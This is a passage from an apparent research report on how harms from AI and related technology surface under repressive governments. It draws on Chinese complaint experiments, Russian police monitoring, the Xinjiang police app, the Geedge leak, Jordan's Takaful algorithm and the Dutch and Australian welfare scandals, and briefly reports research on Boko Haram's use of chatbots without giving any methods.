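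The policy reaches well beyond those five people. EIG Law's *Federal Court Temporarily Blocks Visa Restrictions Targeting Social Media Researchers* (2026) lists misinformation research, fact-checking, content moderation and "trust and safety" work (keeping a platform's users safe) among the work affected. Ars Technica's *Judge* (2026), a news report on the court case, notes that the policy's text authorises officials to investigate but does not require them to deny visas or deport anyone. That power alone may discourage people. In the earlier formula for deciding whether to complain, the chance of reprisal may be small, but a foreign researcher living in the United States could lose both a job and a home.

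The Coalition for Independent Technology Research, which includes Ahmed's and Melford's organisations, sued in March 2026. It argued that the threat had led researchers to avoid public advocacy and to reconsider working in the country, according to the Human Rights Research Center. The coalition had an interest in emphasising this harm, and its claim doesn't show how many studies researchers abandoned or how many harms went unnoticed as a result. Researchers could estimate the loss by comparing how much citizens and non-citizens in the same field published before and after the policy.

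Any loss in detecting AI harms is even less certain, because the policy mainly concerns people who work on social media and disinformation. But these researchers are well placed to notice deepfakes and scams, which make up much of the incident databases. Foreigners who test chatbots for false or hateful answers might also worry that officials would treat their work as censorship.

American courts have restrained several of these measures. On 14 July 2026 Judge James Boasberg suspended the visa policy while the coalition's case continues. The Global Disinformation Index welcomed the order in *A milestone for GDI's free speech* (2026), since the government had used the policy to ban Melford. On 28 August another federal judge ruled that the administration had violated the Constitution by trying to remove international students for pro-Palestinian advocacy, according to CIVICUS Monitor's *International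 students win ruling over pro-Palestine speech*. The plaintiffs included the publisher of the *Stanford Daily*, a student newspaper.

People in closed countries can rarely count on a court for this protection. Even in the United States it is incomplete, because the visa policy is suspended only while the case lasts. A foreign researcher planning a two-year study has to guess how the case will end.

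## Complaint systems run by authoritarian states

Many governments that punish critics also invite complaints. China, Egypt, Russia, Saudi Arabia and Vietnam run websites where citizens can complain to officials, and China also has petition offices, hotlines and phone apps. If these channels work, they are the best evidence against the claim that fire-alarm oversight fails in closed civic space. The evidence, most of it from China, suggests that they work fairly well for some complaints and badly for others, depending largely on whom the complaint would embarrass.

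### Why rulers want complaints

Central governments rely on local officials, who often have reasons to hide bad news. In April 2026 a senior Chinese official called for aggressive oversight of local fire investigations to stop cities from covering up what went wrong, according to Caixin's *China Overhauls Fire-Investigation Protocols to Prevent Local Cover-Ups* (2026). Central governments can send more inspectors, but inspectors can collude with the officials they inspect, which ordinary residents have much less reason to do.

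Rulers also want to know how angry people are. People who fear punishment hide their discontent, so the ruler cannot tell how much of it there is, a problem political scientists call the dictator's dilemma. *Dictatorship and Information* (Dimitrov 2022) studies how the communist governments of Bulgaria and China dealt with this problem. It distinguishes information that the state extracts, mainly through surveillance and informants, from information that citizens volunteer, mainly by complaining. The book treats extraction as the easy part; only some regimes get their citizens to volunteer much information.

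In an interview with the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations (2023), Dimitrov explained why volunteered information is more reliable. People who suspect that someone is watching them may pretend to support the government, while people asking for housing or unpaid wages have no reason to pretend to be content. His claim that people making such requests "don't lie" is too strong, since some of the clients in Prendergast's model ask for benefits they do not deserve. But the government can learn which services people are unhappy with even from an exaggerated request.

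Communist officials also knew that a lack of complaints could be a bad sign. Complaints fell as the Eastern European regimes approached collapse, though Dimitrov had expected to find that they rose. Insiders concluded that people had stopped trusting the government to help. Xi Zhongxun, the father of China's current leader, likewise said that more complaints meant more trust. Dimitrov finds that complaints and protests tend to move in opposite directions. In March 2023, China placed its national petition bureau directly under the State Council, its cabinet, which Dimitrov took as a sign that the government still preferred complaints to protests.

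This is a strong reason to expect that even a very repressive government will want some alarms to reach it, but a weaker reason to expect good information about harm, because a government that collects complaints to measure anger may overlook harms that make nobody angry. Dimitrov also finds that ethnic minorities in Bulgaria and China volunteered very little information, and that both governments resorted to repression and forced assimilation. The people under the heaviest surveillance, such as those in Xinjiang, may therefore be among the least likely to complain about it.

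Good information also does not guarantee a good response. Dimitrov says that by the 1980s Bulgaria's leaders knew in detail how unpopular they were, but the economy was too weak for them to buy back support.

### State-run and independent alarms

*China's post-reform policy implementation gaps*, a dissertation from the University of California, San Diego, applies the theory of fire alarms to China. It argues that market reforms let local officials ignore national policy in ways that the old top-down methods of control did not catch. China's leaders responded by borrowing a democratic technique, giving citizens ways to report local officials.

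The dissertation divides these alarms into two kinds. Governmental alarms, which go through state agencies, are fairly safe for the regime but work poorly because the agencies are under political control. Non-governmental alarms, which go through communication networks and organisations outside the state, work better, even under China's political controls, but are riskier for the government.

The dissertation hypothesizes that leaders allow independent alarms only where the political risk is low. It tests this on three policy areas, of which it considers the seizure of farmland the most politically risky, the safety of food and medicines the least, and protection of the environment somewhere in between. The evidence from all three fits the hypothesis. Alarms are therefore weakest in the most sensitive areas, and the dissertation concludes that China's alarms as a whole will be less effective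 than those of democracies.

The leaders in this account sort problems by political danger, which may have little to do with how much people suffer. A family that loses its farm is probably worse off than a shopper who buys stale food, but the shopper has a better way to get the problem noticed. AI spans several policy areas because companies and governments use similar software for very different purposes. If the dissertation is right, the independent press will probably be freer to criticise a face-recognition system in a shop than the same system in a police station.

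### How officials respond to complaints

In *Sources of Authoritarian Responsiveness* (2016), Chen, Pan and Xu report the largest test of whether Chinese officials answer the public. They searched the websites of all 2,869 Chinese counties for forums and managed to post a request in 2,103 counties. Each request came from an invented man who said that he and his wife had lost their jobs, that they had a sick mother and a son at school to support, and that their residential committee had refused them Dibao, a welfare payment. He asked the county government for help.

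Some counties, chosen at random, received only this message, while the others received a version with a sentence or two added. In one version, the man said that people around him had the same problem and would work out what they could "do together" if the county did not help. In another, he threatened to report the matter to higher officials. In a third, he said he was a loyal, long-standing member of the Communist Party.

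About 32% of the counties that received the plain message replied. Hinting at collective action raised the reply rate by about ten percentage points, and threatening to tell superiors raised it by about eight. Mentioning party loyalty raised it by four points, which could be chance. The hint of collective action also led officials to post more of their replies publicly, perhaps because they wanted the man's neighbours to read them too.

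These figures show that many local officials pay attention to complaints, but they are weak evidence that the complaints achieve anything. Chen and colleagues counted any reply that was not automated, even one that only asked for more details, and their request accused nobody of serious wrongdoing. About 80% of the forums required a name and 60% a phone number. The researchers could invent these, but a person with a real grievance would have had to decide whether to give them. Fewer than 5% of the forums displayed new posts immediately, and on most of the others officials read posts before deciding whether to make them public.

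Buntaine, Greenstone and colleagues (2024), in *Does the Squeaky Wheel Get More Grease?*, measured what complaints achieve. Their experiment covered 24,620 of China's most polluting plants, all of which had automatic monitors that sent hourly emissions data to regulators and the public. From May to December 2020, the researchers checked every day which plants had broken the limits. They had randomly assigned each plant to one of three groups:

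- **No complaint:** for about a seventh of the plants, the researchers did nothing.
- **Private complaint:** for about five-sevenths, a volunteer contacted the local regulator by direct message, website or hotline, or telephoned the company.
- **Public complaint:** for the remaining seventh, a volunteer posted the complaint on Weibo, a Chinese social media platform similar to Twitter, and tagged the local regulator.

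Public complaints reduced later violations by more than 60% compared with no complaint, while private complaints with almost the same wording reduced them by about 25%. Public complaints also lowered the concentration of sulphur dioxide in the plants' emissions by 12.2%. Plants that drew no complaints did not pollute more as a result, so regulators do not seem to have simply shifted their attention away from them.

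The regulators already had the emissions data, so they learned from the complaints only that somebody minded the pollution. Regulators told the researchers that local politicians unofficially asked them to be lenient with important employers, but that unrest could end a career. Buntaine and colleagues infer that public complaints made regulators worry less about growth and more about unrest.

A further test supports this explanation. The researchers paid a marketing firm to add about ten likes and shares to some of the Weibo posts, which would otherwise have averaged fewer than one. Regulators became 40% more likely to reply and nearly 65% more likely to investigate on site. Ten is very few for a national platform, so officials were probably reacting to how far a post might spread.

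To refute the strong form of the claim about closed civic space, a channel would have to alert the authorities to harms they did not know of and lead them to act. The experiment shows that complaints can lead them to act. As for unknown harms, the environment ministry's hotline and website received about 1.86 million complaints between 2017 and 2019, and regulators said they would normally send a team when a complaint named a particular polluter. It is hard to believe that none of those complaints told them anything new. The strong form is almost certainly wrong, at least for pollution in China.

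However, the mechanism may have a limit, because officials responded out of fear that angry people might act together, which the state works hard to prevent. If it succeeded completely, a public complaint would carry no threat, and officials would have less reason to answer it. The complaints also depended on volunteers, who came from three partner non-governmental organisations, according to *Does Citizen Participation Affect Environmental Governance in China?*, a summary by SCCEI, a Stanford research centre. A government that closed such groups would lose some of its most persistent complainants, such as a group in Jiangsu province that filed 1,579 pollution complaints on Weibo in 2018.

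### What officials hide from their superiors

Officials who handle complaints have a reason to conceal the ones that accuse them. This problem arises less often with complaints about pollution, because a polluting factory usually belongs to somebody other than the regulator. Outsiders can rarely see the concealment, because the concealed complaints do not appear in the higher office's records. Pan and Chen (2018) could study it in *Concealing Corruption* because in December 2014 somebody leaked the emails of a propaganda department in south central China.

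The department served a prefecture, the level of government between a county and a province. Part of its job was to collect online complaints and report them to the province. But the prefecture's leaders decided whether the department's head was promoted, so the department was monitoring its bosses. From January to November 2014 it recorded 1,412 separate complaints, passed 590 of them to the province, and kept the rest within the prefecture.

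| What the complaint was about | Recorded | Sent to the province | Share sent |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Wrongdoing by the prefecture | 78 | 17 | 22% |
| Wrongdoing by counties with ties to prefecture leaders | 187 | 71 | 38% |
| Wrongdoing by other counties | 136 | 68 | 50% |
| Everything else, such as schools or rubbish | 1,011 | 434 | 43% |

A county had ties if at least two of the prefecture's leaders had been born or had worked there. The department was most willing to report wrongdoing when the culprits had no ties to the prefecture's leaders. When Pan and Chen control for how serious, common and well documented the complaints were, the low figure for the prefecture's own wrongdoing holds up well, but the difference between the two groups of counties is less certain because it is only weakly significant.

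The department recorded about 1.7 complaints of wrongdoing by unconnected counties for every one about the prefecture itself, but in the reports that reached the province, the ratio was four to one. Even if every complaint in those reports was true, a provincial official who read nothing else would have blamed the counties too much and the prefecture too little. This is very close to the biased sample that the weak form of the claim describes.

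Posting a complaint publicly did not ensure that the province learned of it. All these complaints had appeared online, and most stayed there because they were on websites that the prefecture could not censor. The province could have found them, but it relied on the prefecture to search for them. The prefecture was also much less likely to report complaints that affected a group of people than those that affected one person or household.

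The prefecture could report even an accusation of police violence to the province if doing so suited it, so subject matter alone did not decide which complaints it passed on. It told the province when people in one county accused the head of a police station of torturing suspects into confessing, but not when people in another accused about ten city management officers of beating members of the public.

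The study covers one prefecture and one channel. Provincial leaders might have heard the same complaints by phone, from the petition office or from their own staff. Pan and Chen estimate that between 20% and 83% of Chinese prefectures had leaders with similar career incentives, a range too wide to show how typical this one was. The central government also has better tools than a province. Pan and Chen cite research finding that Weibo posts linking named officials to corruption predicted later corruption charges. Still, by December 2016 the national anti-corruption campaign had not implicated any of the prefecture's leaders, including those whom citizens had accused.

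Across these studies, a complaint is most likely to succeed when it is public, concerns a company or a routine service, and does not embarrass the people who handle it. The last condition seems to matter most, since publicity can push a regulator to act against a factory but did not stop the prefecture from protecting itself.

### Complaints about algorithms in China

The best-documented Chinese case of an outside complaint about algorithms concerns food delivery. Two companies, Meituan and Ele.me, control almost all of the market, and their software assigns orders to riders and sets delivery times. In September 2020 the magazine *Renwu* published "Delivery Riders, Trapped in the System", based on six months of research. According to Chuang (2020), a website that translated the report, it received 3.16 million views through the original Weibo link alone.

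*How Food Delivery Workers Shaped Chinese Algorithm Regulations* (Sheehan and Du, 2022) traces what followed. The original report described riders who ran red lights to meet the software's deadlines and avoid fines, and routes that sent them against traffic or through walls. State media reprinted it and joined in the criticism. The companies responded within a day. Meituan gave riders eight more minutes, and Ele.me let customers choose to wait another five, which many people saw as shifting responsibility to customers.

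In July 2021, seven government bodies told the platforms to replace the "strictest algorithm" for setting delivery times with a more moderate one. A month later, the internet regulator published draft rules on recommendation algorithms, including a provision on software that assigns work. The companies then had to describe their algorithms in a public register. Meituan wrote in its entry that it shows customers the longest of four estimated delivery times. An employee at one of the two companies confirmed to Sheehan and Du that changing the delivery algorithm had become a top engineering priority.

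This case also bears on whether alarms can give the authorities new information. Riders' accidents were already known. In the first half of 2017, one rider was hurt or killed in Shanghai every two and a half days. *Renwu* explained how the software contributed to these accidents. Attribution is one of the six filters that a harm must pass to enter an incident database, and the journalists supplied it.

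The complaint came at a good time, however, because in late 2020 the government was beginning a campaign against large technology companies. It blocked one company's stock market listing and later fined Meituan $530 million. Sheehan and Du doubt that any official ordered the article, but they think censors might have found it too inflammatory a few years earlier. The government would probably have issued some new rules for platforms anyway, but the provision on workers' algorithms is more plausibly due to the article and the anger that followed.

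*Renwu*, which belongs to a state-owned publisher, had limited room for criticism. In March 2020 it published an interview with a coronavirus whistleblower, which censors removed. Six months later it criticised two private companies, and state television took up the issue. The riders had less freedom than the journalists, and when some of them tried to organise strikes, the police detained them. Sheehan and Du call this a familiar approach, in which the government arrests organisers but also fixes some of the problems they complained about.

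More than a year after the first rules, Asian Labour Review's *Reining in the Giants?* found that the riders' problems continued. In September 2024 a rider in Hangzhou collapsed and died after working 18-hour days, according to The Next Web's *China orders its apps to stop sending orders to exhausted drivers*. In 2026 the Communist Party's Central Committee and the State Council issued much stronger rules. Apps must stop sending orders to workers who reach a maximum number of hours. Platforms must negotiate over their algorithms if a union asks, and give it the information it needs. The government wants these practices to be broadly standard by 2027.

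China's new rules create a formal procedure for complaints about algorithms. According to The Next Web, they are stronger on this point than anything in the European Union or the United States. But legal unions in China belong to a federation led by the Communist Party, so the procedure is closer to a state-run channel than an independent one. It is also unclear how officials will enforce the rules. Under earlier rules, companies' official descriptions of their algorithms changed faster than riders' lives did.

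Journalists have influenced Chinese AI policy on more than delivery apps. Sheehan (2024), in *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations*, names investigative journalism and the arrival of face-swap apps among the forces that shaped the country's rules. These cases fit the pattern because the companies were private and the government had its own reasons to control them.

Oversight that relies on complaints is harder when the state runs the system. During the pandemic, phones in China displayed a green, yellow or red health code that decided where a person could go. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) says that the system wrongly gave some people red codes, with no clear explanation or workable way to appeal. In 2022, officials in Henan province reportedly turned bank depositors' codes red to stop them travelling to a protest.

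A depositor who complained to the local government would have been complaining to the people who had reportedly changed the health code. The central government might have been more receptive, since the scandal embarrassed local officials most and misuse of the health code undermined a national programme. The pattern therefore predicts trouble for complaints about state systems only when no higher office wants to hear them, as when national leaders have approved the surveillance themselves.

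The experiments dealt with pollution and welfare, so applying them to AI more widely involves some guesswork. A regulator can check a complaint about a factory against a legal limit and a meter reading. Someone who thinks a scoring model misjudged them usually has no such number, so an official could dismiss the complaint more easily. Pollution also tends to anger a whole neighbourhood at once, while people wrongly refused a loan by an algorithm may never meet. Publicity would probably help a rejected borrower less than it helped the delivery riders, who numbered about six million, were visible on every street and could stop work.

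Local officials would probably hide complaints about their own AI systems because they would still have careers to protect.

### Citizens who monitored Russia's police and courts

Complaints about the police can get results under an authoritarian government, at least for a time. *Oversight of the Legal System in an Authoritarian Regime* (McCarthy, 2025) describes how Russian volunteers checked police stations and courts between 2012 and 2022. The volunteers combined the two kinds of oversight by inspecting these places themselves, as a patrol does, and then complaining to the authorities about what they found.

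Activists in Russia relied on recently passed laws that required state agencies to answer letters from the public within 30 days and police officers to wear name badges. In April 2012, small groups began approaching officers without badges. They carried cards with the text of the law and ready-made complaint forms for the prosecutors who supervise the police, and they filmed each encounter. By the end of the year, activists reported that officers without badges had become the exception.

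The Moscow Helsinki Group, one of Russia's oldest human rights organisations, ran a larger programme, Citizen and Police, with a presidential grant and an agreement with the interior ministry. Between 2013 and 2018, about 500 volunteers visited more than 3,000 police facilities in nearly fifty regions. The group told the police when to expect visitors, and stations welcomed the volunteers and publicised the visits. Some police used the reports to ask again for better buildings and equipment, which their superiors had refused them.

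Volunteers from another group came unannounced and often met hostility. In 2018, an officer in Voronezh threatened some of them with arrest. Unannounced visits also revealed more than announced ones. Several activists told McCarthy that they had returned a week after an announced inspection and found many of the improvements gone.

Most of the successes were small, such as a wheelchair ramp at a courthouse or a working phone number for detainees to call. Occasionally the volunteers prevented a more serious abuse, as when a traffic officer resisted an order to let off a well-connected drunk driver by pointing out that monitors were watching. McCarthy does not think monitoring could have reformed the system and thinks its main benefit was the confidence it gave participants. The evidence comes largely from interviews with 22 committed activists, who may remember their successes better than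 their failures.

The state had reasons to allow this work, since it learned how local police behaved and could present itself as open. The interior ministry's leaders even supported another grant for Citizen and Police. But the authorities increasingly regarded any independent group as a threat. Groups that the government labelled "foreign agents" lost their contacts with senior officials, and a much broader crackdown began in 2021. In January 2023 a court closed the Moscow Helsinki Group, officially because it was registered in Moscow but had worked outside the city.

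Many of the activists McCarthy interviewed have left Russia. No police monitoring campaigns have taken place since the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. One court-watching group, Citizens' Watch in St Petersburg, was still documenting political and war-related trials when McCarthy completed the study.

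## How AI harms in closed countries have come to light

Once a government has closed groups like the Moscow Helsinki Group, people who know about a harm usually need someone abroad to publish it. Five investigations illustrate how this happens, covering violent rumours on Facebook in Myanmar, a police app in Xinjiang, welfare payments in Jordan, a Chinese company that exports internet censorship, and the use of chatbots by Boko Haram, a jihadist movement in Nigeria.

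Not all of these places are closed in CIVICUS's sense, which rates China as closed but Jordan as repressed. Myanmar still had an elected government in 2018, and Nigeria has a lively press, though no reporter can work freely in Boko Haram's camps. Some of the technology is also simpler than what people now call AI. The cases are still useful because anyone trying to expose a harmful AI system in a closed country would face many of the same obstacles.

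### Local people who noticed first

In September 2017, chain messages warning of imminent attacks by Buddhist and Muslim groups spread through Facebook Messenger in Myanmar. The following April, Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, told the news site Vox that the company had caught the messages. "Our systems detect that that's going on," he said, as Gizmodo reported.

Three days after the interview appeared, six local groups contradicted Zuckerberg in an open letter. "Your system, in this case, was us," wrote the Myanmar civil society organizations (2018). They had emailed Facebook on 9 September, when the messages had already been circulating widely for three days. Messenger had no button in Myanmar for reporting a message, and as far as the groups knew, Facebook had no Burmese-speaking staff they could contact directly. They got through because one of them spoke confident English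 and knew senior people at the company. Even so, more than four days passed between the first messages and the warning reaching Zuckerberg. By then, thousands of people, and perhaps hundreds of thousands, had received the messages. The groups linked the messages to at least three violent incidents, though without bloodshed.

People wrote and forwarded these messages, so AI did not cause the harm. The case matters because a company said its detection systems were working when, according to the groups, they had missed the problem. If the groups had kept quiet, the public record would have shown a success. Outside complaints can therefore correct a company's own account as well as reveal unreported harms.

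The groups also had an advantage over the wrongly matched man in the earlier example, because Facebook could remove the messages itself and did not answer to Myanmar's government. The letter criticised an American company rather than the army, which probably made it safer to sign. Reporting on the army was much more dangerous. Freedom House's *Freedom on the Net 2018* (2018) describes how the authorities arrested two Reuters journalists who were investigating a massacre of Rohingya men and boys. A court later sentenced them to seven years in prison.

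Zuckerberg replied to the letter the next day from his personal email address. He apologised for misspeaking and listed steps Facebook was taking, according to Roose and Mozur (2018), in *Zuckerberg Was Called Out Over Myanmar Violence. Here’s His Apology*. The groups answered that his proposals were "nowhere near enough" to give users in Myanmar the same care as users in the United States or Europe. In testimony to a Canadian parliamentary committee, published by openparliament.ca (2019), the journalist Esther Htusan said that Facebook had ignored the groups' warning. That seems too strong, because the letter says that a personal connection got the messages dealt with, but it better describes what came afterwards. Seven months later, Facebook had still not told the groups what had happened or responded to many of the suggestions they made at a briefing in December.

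In Jordan, welfare applicants noticed the problem. The government launched a cash aid programme called Takaful in 2019 with World Bank support, according to the Center for Human Rights and Global Justice's *Technology and Human Rights* (2024). An algorithm ranks eligible households by 57 indicators of income and wealth, and the poorest receive payments. Families that miss out learn only that they are "not among the poorest". Some guessed that their car had counted against them, and many discussed their cases in Facebook groups.

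Human Rights Watch, an international research and campaign group, built on these guesses to describe the system in *Automated Neglect* (2023). Its investigators conducted 70 interviews between October 2021 and April 2023, 45 of them with people who had applied for aid. They also spoke to shopkeepers who fill in applications for a fee, since each had seen dozens of cases. They read posts in two Facebook groups, studied World Bank loan documents, and then put their questions to the National Aid Fund, the agency that runs the programme.

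The agency's answers settled some points that interviews could not. The agency confirmed that owning a car less than five years old automatically excludes a family, and that an older car makes a family less likely to qualify. It disputed several applicants' claim that the form accepts only living expenses that match their income, and said that expenses could exceed income by about 20%. It refused to disclose the full list of indicators or their weights.

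Some faults would have been hard for a single applicant to recognise. The algorithm counts only Jordanian citizens as members of a household, and Jordanian women cannot pass on their citizenship as men can. If a Jordanian woman has a foreign husband and three children without Jordanian citizenship, the algorithm treats the family of five as a household of one. She might know that her payment was small without knowing why. An appeal could correct her case without changing the rule.

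Human Rights Watch used pseudonyms where interviewees asked for them or where a name might endanger someone. Its researchers could otherwise work fairly openly, and met the agency's leaders twice. The investigation's effects are harder to establish. The World Bank defended Takaful as one of the most cost-effective anti-poverty programmes in Jordan, but it was already working with the agency to refine the algorithm and expected to publish an evaluation in July 2023, so any later improvement might have happened without the investigation.

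### An app and a cache of files

Nobody in Xinjiang could have met the police on the record to discuss their software. Since late 2016 the Chinese government has detained Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims there en masse. Credible estimates put the number held in "political education" camps at up to a million. The police use the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, which combines data about residents and flags some as suspicious. Officers then investigate those people, and some are sent to the camps.

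Human Rights Watch first described the platform in February 2018. Early that year it also obtained a copy of the phone app officers use to access it, which Cure53, a security company in Berlin, reverse engineered. Human Rights Watch's *China’s Algorithms of Repression*, published in May 2019, presents the results. The app has officers record details as small as the colour of a person's car. It flags 51 network tools as suspicious, including WhatsApp, and prompts officers to investigate people who use more electricity than normal or often avoid their own front door.

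Residents who had left Xinjiang knew that officials asked strange questions, such as whether they owned exercise equipment, but they could not know that the officials were probably completing tasks set by an app. The researchers made that connection by analysing the app. To check that it was genuine, they showed screenshots to a person who knew the app, and he recognised them.

The researchers had no username or password and did not connect to the police servers. They could reconstruct many of the app's screens and read its code, and so learn what the police told officers to look for. But they had no data on the people the system had flagged, so they could not tell how many there were or how many had been flagged because of a data error.

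The app also scores officials on how well they complete their tasks, so their superiors can check on them without waiting for a complaint. This is a kind of police-patrol oversight, but it measures obedience, so an officer who diligently investigated harmless people would presumably score well. The authorities had designed the system to do most of what Human Rights Watch objected to.

Any pressure had to come from abroad. Human Rights Watch wrote to the state-owned company behind the system and to the subsidiary that had developed the app, but received no reply before publication. It also asked foreign governments to sanction Chen Quanguo, then the Communist Party's leader in Xinjiang. The United States did so in July 2020 and later restricted imports from the region. By then there was much other evidence about the camps, so evidence from the app can explain only a small part of the US response.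 Residents of Xinjiang gained no way to challenge what the platform recorded about them.

The Geedge case began with a much larger body of evidence. Geedge Networks is a Chinese company founded in 2018 by Fang Binxing, often called the father of the Great Firewall, the system that filters China's internet. Global Voices' *How a Chinese company exports the Great Firewall to autocratic regimes* (2025) explains that Geedge's equipment can block websites, cut off a region's internet and locate individual users. Most of this is network filtering, not AI, but a product called Cyber Narrator analyses people's online behaviour and maps whom they know. Geedge began testing it in Xinjiang in 2022.

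About 100,000 of the company's internal documents leaked in 2024, and whoever took them has stayed anonymous. InterSecLab, a digital security laboratory, learned of the data around December 2024, according to the Anonymous Network Community's *The Internet Coup* (2025). It worked with Amnesty International, the Tor Project, the campaign group Justice For Myanmar and several newspapers to index, translate and check the files. This took between nine months and almost a year, depending on the account. The partners published in September 2025, and on 11 September a hacktivist group called Enlace Hacktivista made the files public.

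The release was about 600 gigabytes, but most of that was not material to read. Wu's *Geedge & MESA Leak* lists a single 500-gigabyte archive of software packages. The journalists and campaigners had concentrated on the documents, and the source code was still largely unexamined when they published. Researchers have since used the code to build and run a working copy of the company's firewall.

The documents identify government clients in Kazakhstan, Ethiopia, Pakistan and Myanmar, of which Kazakhstan was the first. When Kassym-Jomart Tokayev became president in 2019, Geedge helped him promote the image of a "state that listens" to civil society, while its tools monitored and manipulated the conversation. Citizens who complained may have revealed information about themselves without knowing it.

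Geedge's deployment in Myanmar began in 2023, two years after a military coup. Justice For Myanmar's *Report reveals how China’s Geedge Networks and Myanmar telecoms companies are enabling* (2025) lists 13 telecommunications companies that the group considers essential to the system. One of them, Frontiir, had received investment from Denmark, Norway and the United Kingdom, and denied helping with censorship or surveillance. The group called for sanctions on Geedge and a criminal investigation of its leaders, but no sanctions seem to have followed.

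Sanctions may have achieved less than the campaigners hoped. Pakistan turned to Geedge in 2023 because Sandvine, a Canadian company, had ended its contract there under pressure from public exposure and American sanctions. Geedge was much less worried about its reputation in the West, and it improved the monitoring system using hardware Sandvine had left behind.

### Interviews with former members of Boko Haram

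Armed groups punish informants at least as severely as governments do, and they don't publish tenders. Antonia Juelich, a researcher at the Cambridge Programme on AI Science & Policy, studied how Boko Haram uses AI through 57 face-to-face interviews with 27 former members in northeast Nigeria, according to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*. She explained in France 24's *How jihadist groups like Boko Haram use AI for acts of terror* (2026) that access depended on trust that had taken almost a decade to build.

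Experts had previously relied on what jihadist groups posted in online forums and Telegram channels, and concluded that the groups used AI mainly for propaganda, disinformation and recruitment. Former members of these groups described AI use in military operations as well. The earlier evidence was biased because it came from what researchers could find online, and a group wants people to see its propaganda but hides its planning.

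The interviews also have gaps. Those who left may differ from those who stayed, and 27 people cannot show how common a practice was throughout the movement. The study does not measure how much AI improved the group's abilities or test whether the methods its members described would get past the newest safeguards. When the study appeared in July 2026, even the most recent interviews, from mid-2025, were about a year old. AI companies can see misuse of their own models sooner, and some publish reports on it.

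The Boko Haram study took years of fieldwork, and the OECD's incident monitor has an entry dated 11 July 2026, the day after the study was published. According to the AI-generated summary in that entry, *Boko Haram Uses AI Chatbots to Enhance Bomb-Making and Attack Tactics* (OECD, 2026), AI "directly improved" the group's operational capabilities. Former members described practical gains, but the study is more cautious about their size. A researcher who used only the database would not see how slowly the evidence had emerged or how uncertain parts of it were.

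### What each kind of evidence can show

Testimony from exiles and former insiders is often the only evidence of what a system did to people. It can cover threats and arrests that officials never recorded. But it comes only from people who got out and were willing to talk, and it starts to go out of date once they leave. Witnesses may also misunderstand the technology. A Takaful applicant, for example, could be wrong about why they were rejected. Investigators can compare accounts for recurring details, but they usually have to withhold names to protect people, which makes their work harder for others to check.

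Leaked files can reveal what officials and companies tell each other in private, including the names of clients. They are especially valuable when a system's victims do not know they are being watched. However, a leak covers only the organisation whose files were leaked, and outsiders cannot arrange one when they need it. Checking the files takes months, since a forged or altered document could discredit the rest. Publishing them in full can also do harm. Other censors can study Geedge's code as easily as its critics can, and Wu warns people to open the files only on an isolated machine because they might contain malware.

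Procurement records are usually safer to use. A government that wants companies to bid for a contract has to tell them what it wants, so even a secretive one may publish a tender. Human Rights Watch used procurement notices to trace the Xinjiang platform to a subsidiary of China Electronics Technology Group Corporation, a large state-owned military contractor. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Myanmar* recounts that Justice For Myanmar had used planning documents to identify Geedge's products in the junta's new censorship system. Such records show who intended to buy what, but they rarely show whether the system works or whom it has hurt. A government can also stop publishing them once it realises that foreigners are reading them.

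Analysis of software shows the instructions a system gives its users, without relying on anyone's memory. Its main weakness is that analysts see only one version of the software. The Xinjiang app dated from November 2017, so it was more than 17 months old when Human Rights Watch published its findings. The method may also become less useful as more of the work moves to large AI models. An app can send a photograph to a model on a server and display the answer. Taking such an app apart would reveal what it collects but very little about how the model judges people.

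With remote measurement, researchers test a system through the internet and record how it behaves. The Open Observatory of Network Interference (OONI) collects test results showing which sites and services people can reach. Lantern (2025), a developer of software for getting around censorship, cites OONI data showing that access to Psiphon, a similar tool, was "highly limited" in Myanmar from June 2024 to March 2025. Repeated tests can show when a block began and whether it is still in place, which a single leak or interview cannot. But volunteers inside the country run many of the tests, and they take a risk by doing so. Surveillance is also much harder to detect this way than blocking, because a system that silently copies messages may not disrupt anything.

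Researchers also have to choose which websites to test, and they will underestimate censorship if the government blocks sites they left out. The Geedge files offer an unusual way to check those choices. Sheffey, Zohaib and colleagues (2026), in *Geedge Cases*, extracted 6,915,266 web domains that the company's systems had targeted in four countries. They compared these with a ranking of the million most popular sites and with lists that Citizen Lab, a Canadian research group, maintains for censorship tests. Such comparisons can show which targets the standard lists leave out.

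Combining methods helps most when they miss different things. In Xinjiang, investigators used the app to explain the questions that residents remembered, residents' accounts to learn about consequences that the app could not show, and procurement notices to identify the supplier. Five more interviews with similar exiles would probably have added less. None of these methods shows how many people were affected in total. Investigators would normally need the operator's own records for that.

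### Slow corrections in the Netherlands and Australia

Two welfare scandals in countries where people can complain freely suggest that repression does not explain every delay in these cases.

In 2014 the Dutch tax authority, suspecting fraud, stopped childcare benefits for a few hundred families who used the same childcare agency in Eindhoven. Eva González Pérez, a lawyer whose husband ran the agency, began challenging the decisions on the parents' behalf. In August 2017 the National Ombudsman, an independent official who investigates complaints against the state, concluded that the authority had treated 232 families unfairly and recommended compensation. Earlier that year one of the authority's legal advisers had reached a similar conclusion in an internal memo, but her superiors did not act on it.

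Journalists at the newspaper *Trouw* and the broadcaster RTL Nieuws took up the story, as did the members of parliament Pieter Omtzigt and Renske Leijten. It emerged that the authority had wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters, often demanding that they repay years of benefits over a small error. A parliamentary inquiry condemned the affair in December 2020, and the government resigned the following month, more than six years after the Eindhoven families lost their payments.

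Software was only part of the scandal, which also involved harsh laws and courts that upheld them. From 2013, the authority had used a self-learning model to select benefit applications for checks, and the model treated foreign nationality as a sign of risk. Parents knew that officials had stopped their money, but they could not see the model. The public learned about it only well after the first complaints, so an investigator who searched early reports for the word "algorithm" might have found nothing.

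Australia's Robodebt scheme caused trouble much faster because it sent people letters demanding money. The system averaged a person's yearly income from tax records over 26 fortnights, although welfare payments depended on actual earnings in each fortnight. Suppose a woman earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and correctly claimed benefits for the other half. The system would divide her A$26,000 total into A$1,000 for every fortnight, including those when she had no income. The government could then demand that she repay benefits she had been entitled to. This calculation is simple arithmetic and hardly AI, but the government applied it automatically to hundreds of thousands of people.

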